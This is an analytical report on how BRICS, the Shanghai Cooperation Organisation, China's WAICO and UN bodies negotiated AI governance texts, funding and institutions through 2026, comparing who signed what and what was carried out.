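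The US State Department has considered making such countries choose. It drafted a letter warning the 35 governments that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by 19 August, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

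Kazakhstan has some protection against this pressure. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of what American nuclear power plants received, more than any country except Canada. It contributes minerals and energy that Pax Silica needs, while its chip and AI model industries are small. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the grouping, had said in January that minerals and semiconductors raise different levels of sensitivity. Kazakhstan's official summary of the WAICO agreement also contains no commitment on sharing data, computing power or controlled technology, so American officials could not yet point to a specific breach in it.

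Central Asian officials did not back down in the weeks after the draft became public. On 18 August the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to jointly build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Six days later Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Mirziyoyev, told a forum in Tashkent that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, while Chinese open-source models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he said. Buying from both is a sensible policy for a government with a small budget, though it may carry diplomatic risks.

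### African governments

Thirteen of WAICO's 37 named signatories are African, and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, gives a fair idea of what they hope for. The strategy prioritizes skills, data, infrastructure, investment and the use of AI in areas such as farming, health and education. It also calls for national rules to protect rights and for AI training data to include African languages and knowledge. The first phase runs to the end of 2026 and mostly involves writing national strategies and finding money. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund, to be financed by public, private and charitable sources.

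China's offer of training, application centres and open models fits this list closely, and Africans had little part in most earlier AI initiatives. Sorabh Bajaj of FLAME University in India, quoted by Outlook Business, thinks WAICO can give developing countries technical capabilities quickly and without Western regulatory demands. But he warns that countries in debt risk "algorithmic lock-in", where leaving a supplier's systems could become too expensive. He advises members to insist on real technology transfer, models they can download and rights over their own data. The WAICO agreement guarantees none of these, so African members would have to secure them in its Council or in separate deals.

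Among African governments, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement and endorsed the New Delhi declaration. South Africa signed only the WAICO agreement, and Rwanda and Morocco endorsed only the New Delhi declaration.

### Shared demands, separate refusals

These governments all complain that a few rich countries and companies own AI technology and write the rules. They also broadly agree on the remedy: cheaper access, help with skills and infrastructure, and a larger role for the UN. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the United States and Europe rarely mention capacity-building or technology assistance in discussions of AI ethics. This is less true now that Washington offers partners its technology through Pax Silica, but it helps explain why a Chinese offer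 of 5,000 training places gets attention.

Their signatures show how far the agreement goes.

| Government | New Delhi declaration (2026) | SCO AI statement (2025) | WAICO agreement (2026) | Pax Silica (by August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Not named | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | Not an SCO member | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

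India accepts much of China's language about development and equal rights but will not join the institution. Brazil joined but is drafting a law that imposes duties Chinese diplomats have never asked other countries to adopt. The Central Asian states signed nearly everything from Beijing but will not commit to it exclusively. Even Tajikistan, which has few suppliers besides China, endorsed the New Delhi text alongside the United States.

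Russia has had less success than China with India, Brazil and the Central Asian states. Organisations from these countries have signed its ethics code, but none of the countries' governments has, and the only Russian AI project that SCO leaders praised in their 2025 statement was a conference. Jiang's report lists many differences among BRICS members, including in their regulation, their reliance on Western technology and their understanding of AI sovereignty. The members have to overcome these differences each time they agree on a new AI text.

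## What have BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation agreed about AI?

When members disagree, BRICS countries look for wording that all of them can adopt, while the SCO lets a member stay out of a text or project it dislikes. As a result, BRICS has the fuller set of principles on AI, and the SCO has the longer list of programmes, roadmaps and memoranda. Neither has its own AI fund or a rule that a member could be penalised for breaking.

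### The Rio statement of 2025

BRICS leaders used to address AI in short passages of their general declarations, but at the Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025 they adopted a separate Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. In the summit's main declaration, BRICS (2025) emphasized the importance of this statement and of a text on climate finance.

The BRICS statement on AI has an introduction and 21 short paragraphs in five parts. The leaders call the paragraphs guidelines and restrict them to non-military AI. They say governments should apply the guidelines through domestic or "applicable international frameworks", which leaves each government to decide how, and in practice whether, to do so.

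The first part concerns who makes the rules. The leaders put the United Nations at the centre and wanted developing countries to have a real part in its decisions. They also wrote that fragmentation and duplication of AI governance "must be avoided at all costs", the strongest wording in the statement. Within three weeks China proposed WAICO, and by the end of July 2026 seven of the ten BRICS members had signed its founding agreement. The Rio text allows "complementary" regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks, but a new organisation with its own council, secretariat and dues seems to be clear duplication.

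The leaders also affirmed every country's right to write its own AI rules while upholding fundamental rights. In the second part, on markets, data and technology, they asked governments to avoid regulatory fragmentation. These aims conflict, because ten countries that each write their own rules will probably produce ten different sets. To reconcile them, the leaders relied on interoperable standards, which let systems built in different places work together but can't settle whether a person refused a loan by a machine has the right to a human review.

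On competition, the leaders asked for fair and transparent market regulation but proposed no particular measure, such as a limit on mergers or a duty to open platforms to rivals. They were a little more concrete about access to technology, where they wanted cooperation on "critical components", which must mainly mean chips, and fewer obstacles to financing AI research. They did not mention the United States or its export controls.

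The passage on intellectual property is one of the most specific. The leaders wanted copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI, payment for creators (a Brazilian demand), and transparency about models' inputs and outputs. They encouraged open models, especially small, specialised ones that need less computing power, and wanted researchers to be able to inspect and audit them. They also wanted the public sector and UN agencies to help set technical standards, so that the standards do not shut out smaller companies and poorer countries.

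The third part covers development, the environment, work and education. The leaders recognised that AI could create jobs but also displace workers, make work more intense and threaten workers' dignity. They listed ways AI harms the environment, from water use to electronic waste. They worried that people who rely too heavily on AI may become worse at thinking and deciding for themselves, an unusual concern in a diplomatic text.

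The fourth part most resembles a conventional ethics code. It covers bias, cultural diversity, human oversight, false content and misuse, and refers to UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics. The leaders named women, minorities, people with disabilities, children and the elderly among the groups that biased systems most often harm, and asked for independent audits. The short last part contains a paragraph on artificial general intelligence and a promise to promote the guidelines in other international forums.

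### Which demands are firm

Most of the qualifications in the Rio statement apply to particular subjects. For each subject, the table lists the most specific demand and the limit the drafters attached to it.

| Subject | Most specific demand | Limit attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Safe access to good data for developing countries | Laws on privacy, personal data, algorithmic transparency, intellectual property and national security |
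| Competition | Fair and transparent market rules | Domestic law and applicable international agreements |
| Open source | Open models that outsiders can inspect and audit | "in line with national policies and priorities" |
| Intellectual property | Protection against unauthorised AI use, with fair payment | A balance with transparency and technology transfer, under domestic and international law |
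| Risks | Joint action on immediate and long-term risks | "in accordance with national policies and security considerations" |
| Work | Protection of workers' rights and wellbeing | None |
| Environment | Less energy and water use, emissions and waste from AI itself | None |
| Bias | Independent audits and standards for assessing bias | None |

The demands are most limited where governments would have to give something up. A ministry can cite national security or privacy to withhold health data, and national priorities to keep a state-funded model closed. The demands without such limits would fall mostly on companies, as developers and employers.

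Even these demands would be hard to enforce. The leaders wanted independent audits for bias but did not specify who would do them, which systems they would cover or what should happen after a bad result. They set no deadline for any of the 21 paragraphs and assigned no official to check progress.

Still, Brazil got more into this text than might have been expected from a group that includes China, Iran and Russia. The ten governments, including India's, agreed to keep ultimate authority with humans and to audit for bias. But the declaration from India's own AI summit seven months later left out human oversight, probably because it also had to suit the United States, which is not a BRICS member.

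### From Kazan to New Delhi

The Rio statement is unusually detailed for a BRICS text on AI. The Kazan declaration, adopted in October 2024 under Russia's chairmanship, treated AI briefly and mainly as an opportunity for development. BRICS issued no separate AI statement at Kazan, and the declaration contained nothing comparable to the Rio statement's passages on creators or workers.

In the New Delhi declaration of 12 September 2026, BRICS leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all" (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, Xinhua, 2026). The Rio statement had opened by describing AI as a chance to move towards "a more equitable future". The phrases are compatible, but the change in emphasis reflects the change of chair from Brazil to India.

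India's influence was already visible in May 2026, when BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi. According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, the ministers pointed to AI's opportunities for growth and sustainable development. They called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, for safe, secure, reliable and inclusive systems, and for attention to AI in science. These points closely follow four of the seven pillars of the AI summit India hosted in February. The September sentence on opportunities is similar enough to the ministers' version to suggest that officials had settled much of the AI language by May.

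India ended the May meeting with a chair's statement instead of a joint declaration because of the dispute over the Middle East. *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) records "differing views among some members" about the region. Footnotes to two other paragraphs, on the Palestinian Authority's role in Gaza and on shipping in the Red Sea, note that an unnamed member had reservations. The rest of the document presents the ministers as agreeing on subjects including trade law, food reserves and the protection of big cats.

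This format preserved most of the negotiators' work, including on AI. But it has less authority than a joint declaration because it is the host's record of a meeting, and a member that later dislikes a passage can point out that it never adopted the text. A dispute over a war can therefore weaken the passages on AI even when nobody objects to them.

By September, the BRICS leaders had again agreed on a joint declaration. Hindustan Times put AI in the headline of its report on the summit's main results, *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026). In the English text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026), the leaders welcomed more than 400 meetings held in 30 Indian cities during the year, a figure that measures effort better than results.

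### The SCO's first AI programme and the Chengdu roadmap

The SCO made a detailed AI agreement before BRICS did. In Samarkand on 16 September 2022, its science and technology ministries adopted a programme of cooperation on developing AI. The programme's Russian text has signature lines for eight ministries, one for each member at the time, including India's.

The programme covers eleven kinds of cooperation between ministries, including joint research, support for start-ups, attracting investment, training staff and improving access to hardware and data. Only one concerns ethics. Ministries would share their experience of legal and ethical rules for people's interaction with AI, to stimulate AI's development and use. Ethics served mainly to help the technology spread, although the programme's principles include protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms.

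The programme left projects to interested members, who would make a separate agreement for each one. A working group would write a roadmap of practical activities. This took almost three years, and members agreed on the roadmap in Chengdu, China, on 12 June 2025. In the Tianjin Declaration that September, the leaders called for its implementation and, in the translation published by Geopolitechs, linked it to making AI safer, more controllable, more transparent and fairer. They did not list any of its projects, so readers cannot judge from the declaration whether the roadmap is on schedule.

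The leaders also took note of proposals for an SCO mechanism for AI cooperation and another for frontier technologies but, as in New Delhi, this did not commit them to anything.

### The Tianjin statement on AI

India stayed out of the separate AI statement of 1 September 2025. The leaders of Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan nevertheless issued it in the name of the SCO's Council of Heads of State and referred throughout to "the member states".

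The statement lists seven intended actions. The leaders supported the UN, welcomed Chinese and Russian projects, and wanted to connect their AI infrastructure, train specialists, and share research and teaching materials. They wanted the SCO Interbank Consortium, a network of members' development and state banks, to help finance AI projects. They also wanted international AI regulation to balance development and security.

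In the SCO's official Russian text, the member states "intend" to take the seven actions, which is softer than the "will" in the English translation. In both versions, financial support for projects and cooperation on AI applications are voluntary.

The BRICS leaders in Rio needed consensus. They did not name China's Global AI Governance Initiative, Russia's ethics code or any other member's national AI project, because India and others would have had to endorse it. In Tianjin, China and Russia got praise for their own projects but lost India's signature. A government that wants the widest support for its framework will find BRICS useful only if it accepts that the joint text will not name the framework.

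### The Bishkek package

The SCO's next summit, held in Bishkek from 31 August to 1 September 2026, produced 28 documents, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the 26th Meeting of the Council* (2026). The Kyrgyz news site K-News published the full list. Heads of state signed 24 of them, and the other four were signed alongside the meeting. Two of the 28 are about AI.

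The first AI document is a concept for building regional data centres and computing capacity and for developing an AI industry within the SCO, which Central Asian governments have been asking for. A concept is the first step in the SCO's process and normally leads to a programme, then a roadmap, then separate agreements among the members that want to take part. At the Samarkand programme's slow pace, the computing plan's roadmap would arrive in mid-2029. It might go faster, since leaders have approved the concept themselves and several want to host the centres.

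The second document is a memorandum between members' governments on cooperation in AI. In the Bishkek Declaration, which Xinhua published in Chinese, the leaders mentioned the safe use of AI and threats to life and national sovereignty, then stressed the importance of signing the memorandum. K-News lists the memorandum's title but not the governments that signed it.

The declaration gives some indication of India's position. Modi attended the summit and, according to IANS, signed a number of documents with the other leaders. The passage on China's Belt and Road programme, which India does not support, names the eight members that back it and leaves India out. The AI passage makes no such exception, so India seems to have had no strong objection to the memorandum and may have signed it. That would fit its earlier acceptance of general SCO language on AI.

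In a speech published as *Toward Higher-Quality Development of The Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xi Jinping promised that China would develop an international AI application cooperation centre with the other SCO countries. He also promised 100 technology projects, but these are not limited to AI and could be mostly in other fields, such as farming or energy.

China had already proposed the AI centre at a China–SCO forum in Tianjin in 2025. CADE's *SCO members invited to join new AI cooperation plan* reports that the plan then was to train people, build industrial partnerships and cooperate on open-source services. Xi repeated the offer at that year's summit (CGTN, 2025). In July 2026 he included the SCO among six regional groups that would get such centres, and he offered it again in Bishkek. Each time, the centre was still a future project. China probably does intend to build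 it, but it seems to have found that it can announce the same centre at several summits before anyone asks for details.

### Who writes the texts

The country holding the annual chair has the most influence over a BRICS text because BRICS has no permanent secretariat and the chair's officials prepare the drafts. That is why Brazil's concerns dominate the Rio statement and India's are so visible in 2026. Every member must still agree to the text, but other delegations have to work to remove what they dislike.

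The SCO also rotates its chair, but it has a permanent secretariat in Beijing, and its official languages are Russian and Chinese. The Samarkand programme has one original, with equally valid Russian and Chinese texts. Indian and Pakistani officials negotiate from translations, which gives the founding members an advantage on wording. The chair can still put its own subjects on the agenda.

The SCO and BRICS chairs will both be awkward for India over the next year. Pakistan has taken over the SCO for 2026–2027 and made AI one of its priorities. According to CADE, it proposed a framework for "sovereign" AI infrastructure and governance. China is due to chair BRICS in 2027. After a year of drafting texts itself, India will then have to respond to AI drafts written by its two main rivals. It can still block a BRICS text or stay out of an SCO one, but neither would let it write the alternative.

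### Who pays

China has offered most of the money in the SCO. At the Tianjin summit in 2025, Xi promised 2 billion yuan (about $281 million) in grants to other members that year and 10 billion yuan in loans to banks in the Interbank Consortium over three years, according to China Daily. None of this was reserved for AI. Split equally among the nine other members, the grants would come to about $31 million each, which would cover only a small part of the cost of a large data centre.

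Access to the loans is also uneven. Iran is one of the nine governments that hoped to fund AI through the consortium, but its bank has not been able to join. In Bishkek, the leaders asked for a quick solution.

The planned SCO Development Bank could eventually change this. In 2025, Xi called for it to be set up as soon as possible. A year later, the Bishkek Declaration noted progress among the "relevant" members, which implies that some members are not taking part. President Mirziyoyev of Uzbekistan wanted to move from agreeing general principles to a practical launch, according to his office's text of his speech. He proposed that heads of government choose a first set of projects, including digital infrastructure. Kyrgyzstan, the host, also asked for faster work on the bank, according to the Bishkek newspaper VB.KG.

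In principle, BRICS is better equipped to fund AI projects than the SCO, which has an AI programme but no bank. The five original BRICS members founded the New Development Bank, which has lent for infrastructure since 2016. But BRICS has no AI programme, and in the Rio statement its leaders mentioned multilateral development banks only in general, as one source of help with gaps in AI infrastructure. They assigned the New Development Bank no sum or task.

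### What the two groups have carried out

Progress on the promised institutions is easier to track than progress on the principles, because no one measures whether the Rio statement has made workers or creators better off.

| Pledge | When made | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SCO roadmap for its AI programme | September 2022 | Agreed in June 2025 |
| China–SCO digital economy platform | September 2025 | Opened the day after the summit |
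| China–SCO AI application centre | 2025 | Promised again in September 2026 |
| SCO Development Bank | Xi sought early creation in 2025 | Not yet launched |
| SCO regional computing centres | September 2026 | Concept approved |
| BRICS support for the UN's AI panel and dialogue | July 2025 | UN agreed terms in August 2025; dialogue met in July 2026 |

BRICS members backed the panel and the dialogue, but the whole General Assembly had to agree their terms, so BRICS can claim only part of the credit. China also launched a China–BRICS AI centre in 2024. This is a Chinese project for BRICS countries, as the group as a whole neither funds nor runs it.

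Chinese state media make a stronger case for the SCO. In June 2026 Xinhua listed a 5G network in Kyrgyzstan built with Chinese companies, a telemedicine platform covering Tajikistan, and an AI system for vocational training in Uzbekistan. It also reported that the share of Kyrgyz people online had risen from 43 to more than 70 per cent, partly because of the 5G network. Xiao Bin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the agency that SCO digital cooperation was moving from planning to practice.

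These projects are useful, but each one is a deal between China and a single country that would probably have happened without the SCO. Only the Uzbek project clearly involves AI. Kyrgyz internet use would also have grown somewhat anyway, as phones and data became cheaper.

The SCO is slow even on security, the subject it was founded for. In 2025, members set up a centre in Tashkent to respond to security threats and an anti-drug centre in Dushanbe. A year later in Bishkek, the leaders were still approving their regulations, and Russia was still asking for the centres to start work. Computing centres would need far more money, electricity and imported equipment than either.

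The heads of government met in Dushanbe on 20 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *SCO urges efforts to narrow digital divide among member states* (2026), they stressed equal access to AI for all members, respect for national interests and the peaceful use of science. Xinhua reported no sites or budget for the computing centres. At the same meeting, Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, proposed an SCO network of AI centres, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Kazakhstan's president had made the same proposal in Bishkek seven weeks earlier.

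## How do these governments use the United Nations to promote their positions?

BRICS and SCO leaders put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance in nearly every text they agree on, partly because developing countries hold a majority there. The Group of 77 (G77), a negotiating bloc of developing countries, has 134 of the UN's 193 members, and China usually joins its statements. Together they have enough votes to pass any General Assembly resolution, even one that needs a two-thirds majority, but they seldom all vote together on AI. Chinese diplomats won very wide support in 2024 by dropping the parts of their draft that others disliked. Russian diplomats pressed ahead to a vote in 2026 without consensus, and fewer than half of UN members voted with them.

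### What a General Assembly resolution can do

General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations that governments can legally ignore. But the Assembly has power over the UN itself, where it can create bodies, appoint their members, decide when they meet and ask the secretary-general for reports. It can also pay for these bodies, though on AI it has mostly told officials to manage "within existing resources".

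Delegates also reuse wording. Diplomats call a phrase the Assembly has already accepted "agreed language", and a delegation that wants to remove it from the next text has to explain what has changed. This is why governments spend months negotiating the wording of non-binding texts.

Most resolutions pass without a vote, but any member can ask for one. Passing an AI resolution by majority vote is a weak result, because the countries that build most of the technology may have voted against it.

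### Two resolutions from 2024

The United States moved first, submitting *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* to the UN General Assembly with 55 sponsors, among them Brazil, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan and Zambia. By the time the Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March 2024, the United States had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*.

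The General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on 1 July, both without a vote. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports that China's resolution had over 140 co-sponsors. The US-led resolution had more than 120, and the Assembly has only 193 members, so more than 65 countries must have sponsored both.

In both texts, the Assembly "resolves to bridge" AI and other digital divides between and within countries. Both cover only non-military AI and define safe, secure and trustworthy systems in almost the same words, as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and respectful of human rights, though the American definition adds privacy. Both support technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which means the technology's owner has to consent, and both call for more languages in training data.

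China's resolution even took the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" from the American resolution that the Assembly adopted in March, though it looks like a Chinese response to American export controls. The American resolution used the phrase in a long paragraph on companies and competition. China gave it a separate paragraph and addressed it to the whole international community.

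| Subject | US-led text, March 2024 | China-led text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | States should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | General respect for human rights |
| Testing and risk | Tests before release; ways for outsiders to report flaws and incidents | General references to risk |
| Protection for users | Labels on AI-made content, privacy safeguards, explanation and redress for automated decisions | Measures against bias |
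| Data | Trusted flows across borders | No equivalent |
| Help for poorer countries | Funding, technical assistance, access to data and computing | Funding, technical assistance, joint laboratories, training centres and courses |
| Equality between states | Effective participation for developing countries | Also "equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI |
| Role of the UN | Contributes to global consensus on safe AI | "Central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
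| Follow-up | No new report | Report by the secretary-general on developing countries' difficulties |

The firmest sentence in either text is in the American one, which calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot be operated lawfully or that pose undue risks to people's rights. China and Russia let it pass, which was easy because each government decides for itself which of its systems fit that description.

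China's own text changed a great deal before it passed. Lynch (2024), in *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet*, described a May 2024 draft that applied "sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs" to AI, expected technology companies to respect the laws of countries they sell to, and expressed deep concern about sanctions. The draft did not mention human rights. American and European delegates called it unbalanced, and the Americans refused any wording that questioned their right to impose sanctions.

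All of that is missing from the adopted version, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It mentions human rights five times, twice in the titles of earlier UN texts. The sanctions passage became a remark that actions inconsistent with international law "could hinder" the development of AI, which the United States can read as not referring to its export controls. The draft gave the UN a central role in AI governance, but the adopted text refers instead to its existing central role in development cooperation.

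China gave up most of what was distinctively Chinese in the draft to win its 140 co-sponsors. It kept the subject, capacity-building, and its position as the country that had raised it. Chinese officials have cited the resolution ever since, and it probably helped them more than the original wording would have in a contested vote.

### The Group of Friends

China and Zambia formed the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building to follow up the resolution. Their ambassadors co-chair it, and delegates from several dozen countries attended its first meeting in December 2024.

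Governments join the group without signing a treaty, so its membership is hard to determine. Membership is also a weak sign of political support, since a government can attend for the training offers without sharing any of China's views on sovereignty. The nine SCO governments behind the Tianjin statement praised the group in 2025, so its strongest supporters are probably much the same states that support China's other projects. Zambia is more useful to Beijing than another close ally would be because it sponsored the American resolution as well as working on the Chinese one, and has since shown that it will not vote for a text just because its partners like it.

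### The Global Digital Compact

While UN members were passing the two resolutions, they were also negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a broad statement on technology. World leaders adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

China's amendments were much like its draft resolution. According to Lynch, it wanted governments to act urgently against online "misbehaviors", including information that endangers national security, and wanted economic development recognised as the "primary and basic human right". China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria proposed deleting a UN service that would advise governments on human rights and technology. Japan also wanted the service removed because it was sceptical of new institutions, while the United States was open to keeping it. At one stage China, Russia and the United States all rejected the same draft,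 according to Devex's *Who will control the internet*, though for different reasons.

The final Compact is non-binding. According to *UN avoids surrendering the internet to Russia and China for now*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, international human rights law had become one of the Compact's foundations. The advisory service survived in a weaker form, and China accepted the outcome.

Russia wanted the UN's Pact for the Future to include a line against UN interference in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, moved that the General Assembly not consider the amendment, and 143 members agreed. Only six voted with Russia, including Belarus, Iran and Nicaragua. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, acknowledged that Russia had distanced itself from the consensus and argued that the UN should now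 give more weight to the Global South, although the African countries had opposed Russia on the amendment.

The Compact's main decision on AI was to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting. It left open how the two would work, which took another eleven months to settle. It also asked the secretary-general for ideas on voluntary funding for AI capacity-building.

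### Who would control the Panel?

The G77 and China wanted governments in charge of the UN's planned scientific panel on AI. Iraq set out their position in March 2025 in the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which proposed that a plenary of government representatives sit above the scientists and that states elect the Panel's leadership. The bloc compared its training plans for the Panel with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and its proposed structure was also similar. In the IPCC, scientists write the reports and governments approve the summaries line by line.

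There is a reasonable case for giving governments a role in the panel. A finance minister is more likely to act on a report that the minister's own government helped to approve, and developing countries had good reason to expect that a panel chosen purely on scientific reputation would come mostly from a few rich countries. The case against is that governments would use the plenary to remove what they did not like. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc before moving to an American think tank, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that rich countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. He also notes that IPCC reports take six or seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI.

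In June 2025 the bloc told the negotiators that it could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that works on human rights online. Spain and Costa Rica, which ran the talks, then revised the draft. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), does not meet most of the bloc's March demands about structure.

| What the G77 and China wanted | What the Assembly adopted |
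|---|---|
| A plenary of governments above the experts | 40 experts in a personal capacity, with no plenary |
| Leaders elected by states | Leaders elected by the experts |
| Fair geographical balance | Balance required, with at most two members of one nationality |
| Separate government and stakeholder tracks in the Dialogue | One plenary for everyone, with a high-level government segment |
| A stand-alone Dialogue in a fixed place | Two days beside other UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York |
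| Policy recommendations or shared frameworks | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| No high-level review | An optional decision on the future of both bodies in the Compact's review |

The June draft, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), listed "capacity gaps" as a topic without elaborating. The final version adds access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills for developing countries, as well as open-source software and open models. The June draft gave weight to nominations from states and from others, while the final version mentions only those from states. Russia and China could therefore expect the secretary-general to seriously consider their candidates.

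The third draft would have started consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The adopted text instead has the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. This late change may matter more than the rest. The new consultations are much weaker than a commitment to negotiate rules, but they give governments that want rules a place to ask for them.

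The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the UN's summary, Iraq said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but that this should not be mistaken for giving up its priorities. The United States did not ask for a vote on it, though at the same meeting it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against.

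### Washington calls a vote

The American position had hardened by the time the Dialogue launched that September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and no other country joined him, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. China replied that governance must not become a game for a club of wealthy nations. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger* reported that Iran reopened the argument about control, insisting that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

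Guterres chose the members from applicants to an open call. More than 2,600 people applied, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, according to AP (2026). He then sent the Assembly a single list of 40. The members include two Americans, both university professors, and two Chinese, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the cloud-computing specialist Wang Jian.

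On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and told the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She objected that the selection had not been transparent and said the United States would not cede authority to bodies open to influence from "authoritarian regimes seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies".

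The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, alongside Russia and China.

The replies reported in the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* were mild. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter, as did Mexico. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain wanted the Panel to publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. The founding resolution contains no such rules.

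The American charge of overreach is hard to support from the text, which limits the Panel to "non-prescriptive" reports and does not let the Dialogue adopt rules. Two years earlier, the Assembly had acknowledged in a resolution written by the United States that the UN "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe AI. Lovelace began her objection "with sovereignty in mind", as Chinese and Russian diplomats usually begin theirs.

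Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, who chairs the commission for Russia's ethics code. Candidates have to disclose such interests, but the resolution does not bar anyone who has them. Pressure could also come from companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

### The first Dialogue

The Panel had about three months to write its preliminary report, which came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven areas, including AI science, economic effects, human rights and child safety. The members' central warning to governments was that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

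About 1,500 delegates met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily listed four themes: AI's opportunities and impact, capacity-building, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. These themes are broad enough that a ministry from almost any country could find one that matches its interests.

According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the meeting called for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance. This is Xinhua's summary of the speeches, since the Dialogue has no procedure for adopting a declaration. Guterres wanted any future agreement to put safety first, especially children's safety. Participants asked for a move from abstract ethics to implementation, as people at AI conferences have for some years.

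The tangible products were the Panel's report and the summary that the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, had to write. Neither document commits a government to anything. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should produce more because its co-chairs have to look for common understandings.

China used the meeting well. Song Haitao presented the Panel's work on the management and reliability of AI. According to Xinhua, he told delegates that countries in the Global South lacked the capacity to evaluate systems, audit their safety and write standards, and that China was systematically building this capacity through the UN. The first point is a fair finding. The second is the Chinese government's own description of its policy, although Song was there as an independent expert and may well believe it.

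By September 2026, AI had become a common subject at the UN. That month, 128 delegations raised it in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

### Russia tries for a resolution of its own

In late November 2026, Russia put its own draft on AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly still has to vote on it, which it usually does in December.

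The draft appeared no more radical than the resolutions that passed without a vote. The objections were partly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that Russia was trying to shape a separate digital policy process, presumably the Compact's 2027 review, before anyone had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected on similar grounds. The United States added that the draft favoured particular technologies over others, and Britain pointed out that it lacked consensus. Russia denied that the draft would duplicate anything. Cuba defended it as a way to give developing countries a real part in making the technology and its rules.

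Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, told Sputnik that the draft had passed despite Western opposition (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). In remarks carried by Vesti, the news site of Russian state television, he described its supporters as states that want a digital future free of dictates from a few countries and corporations.

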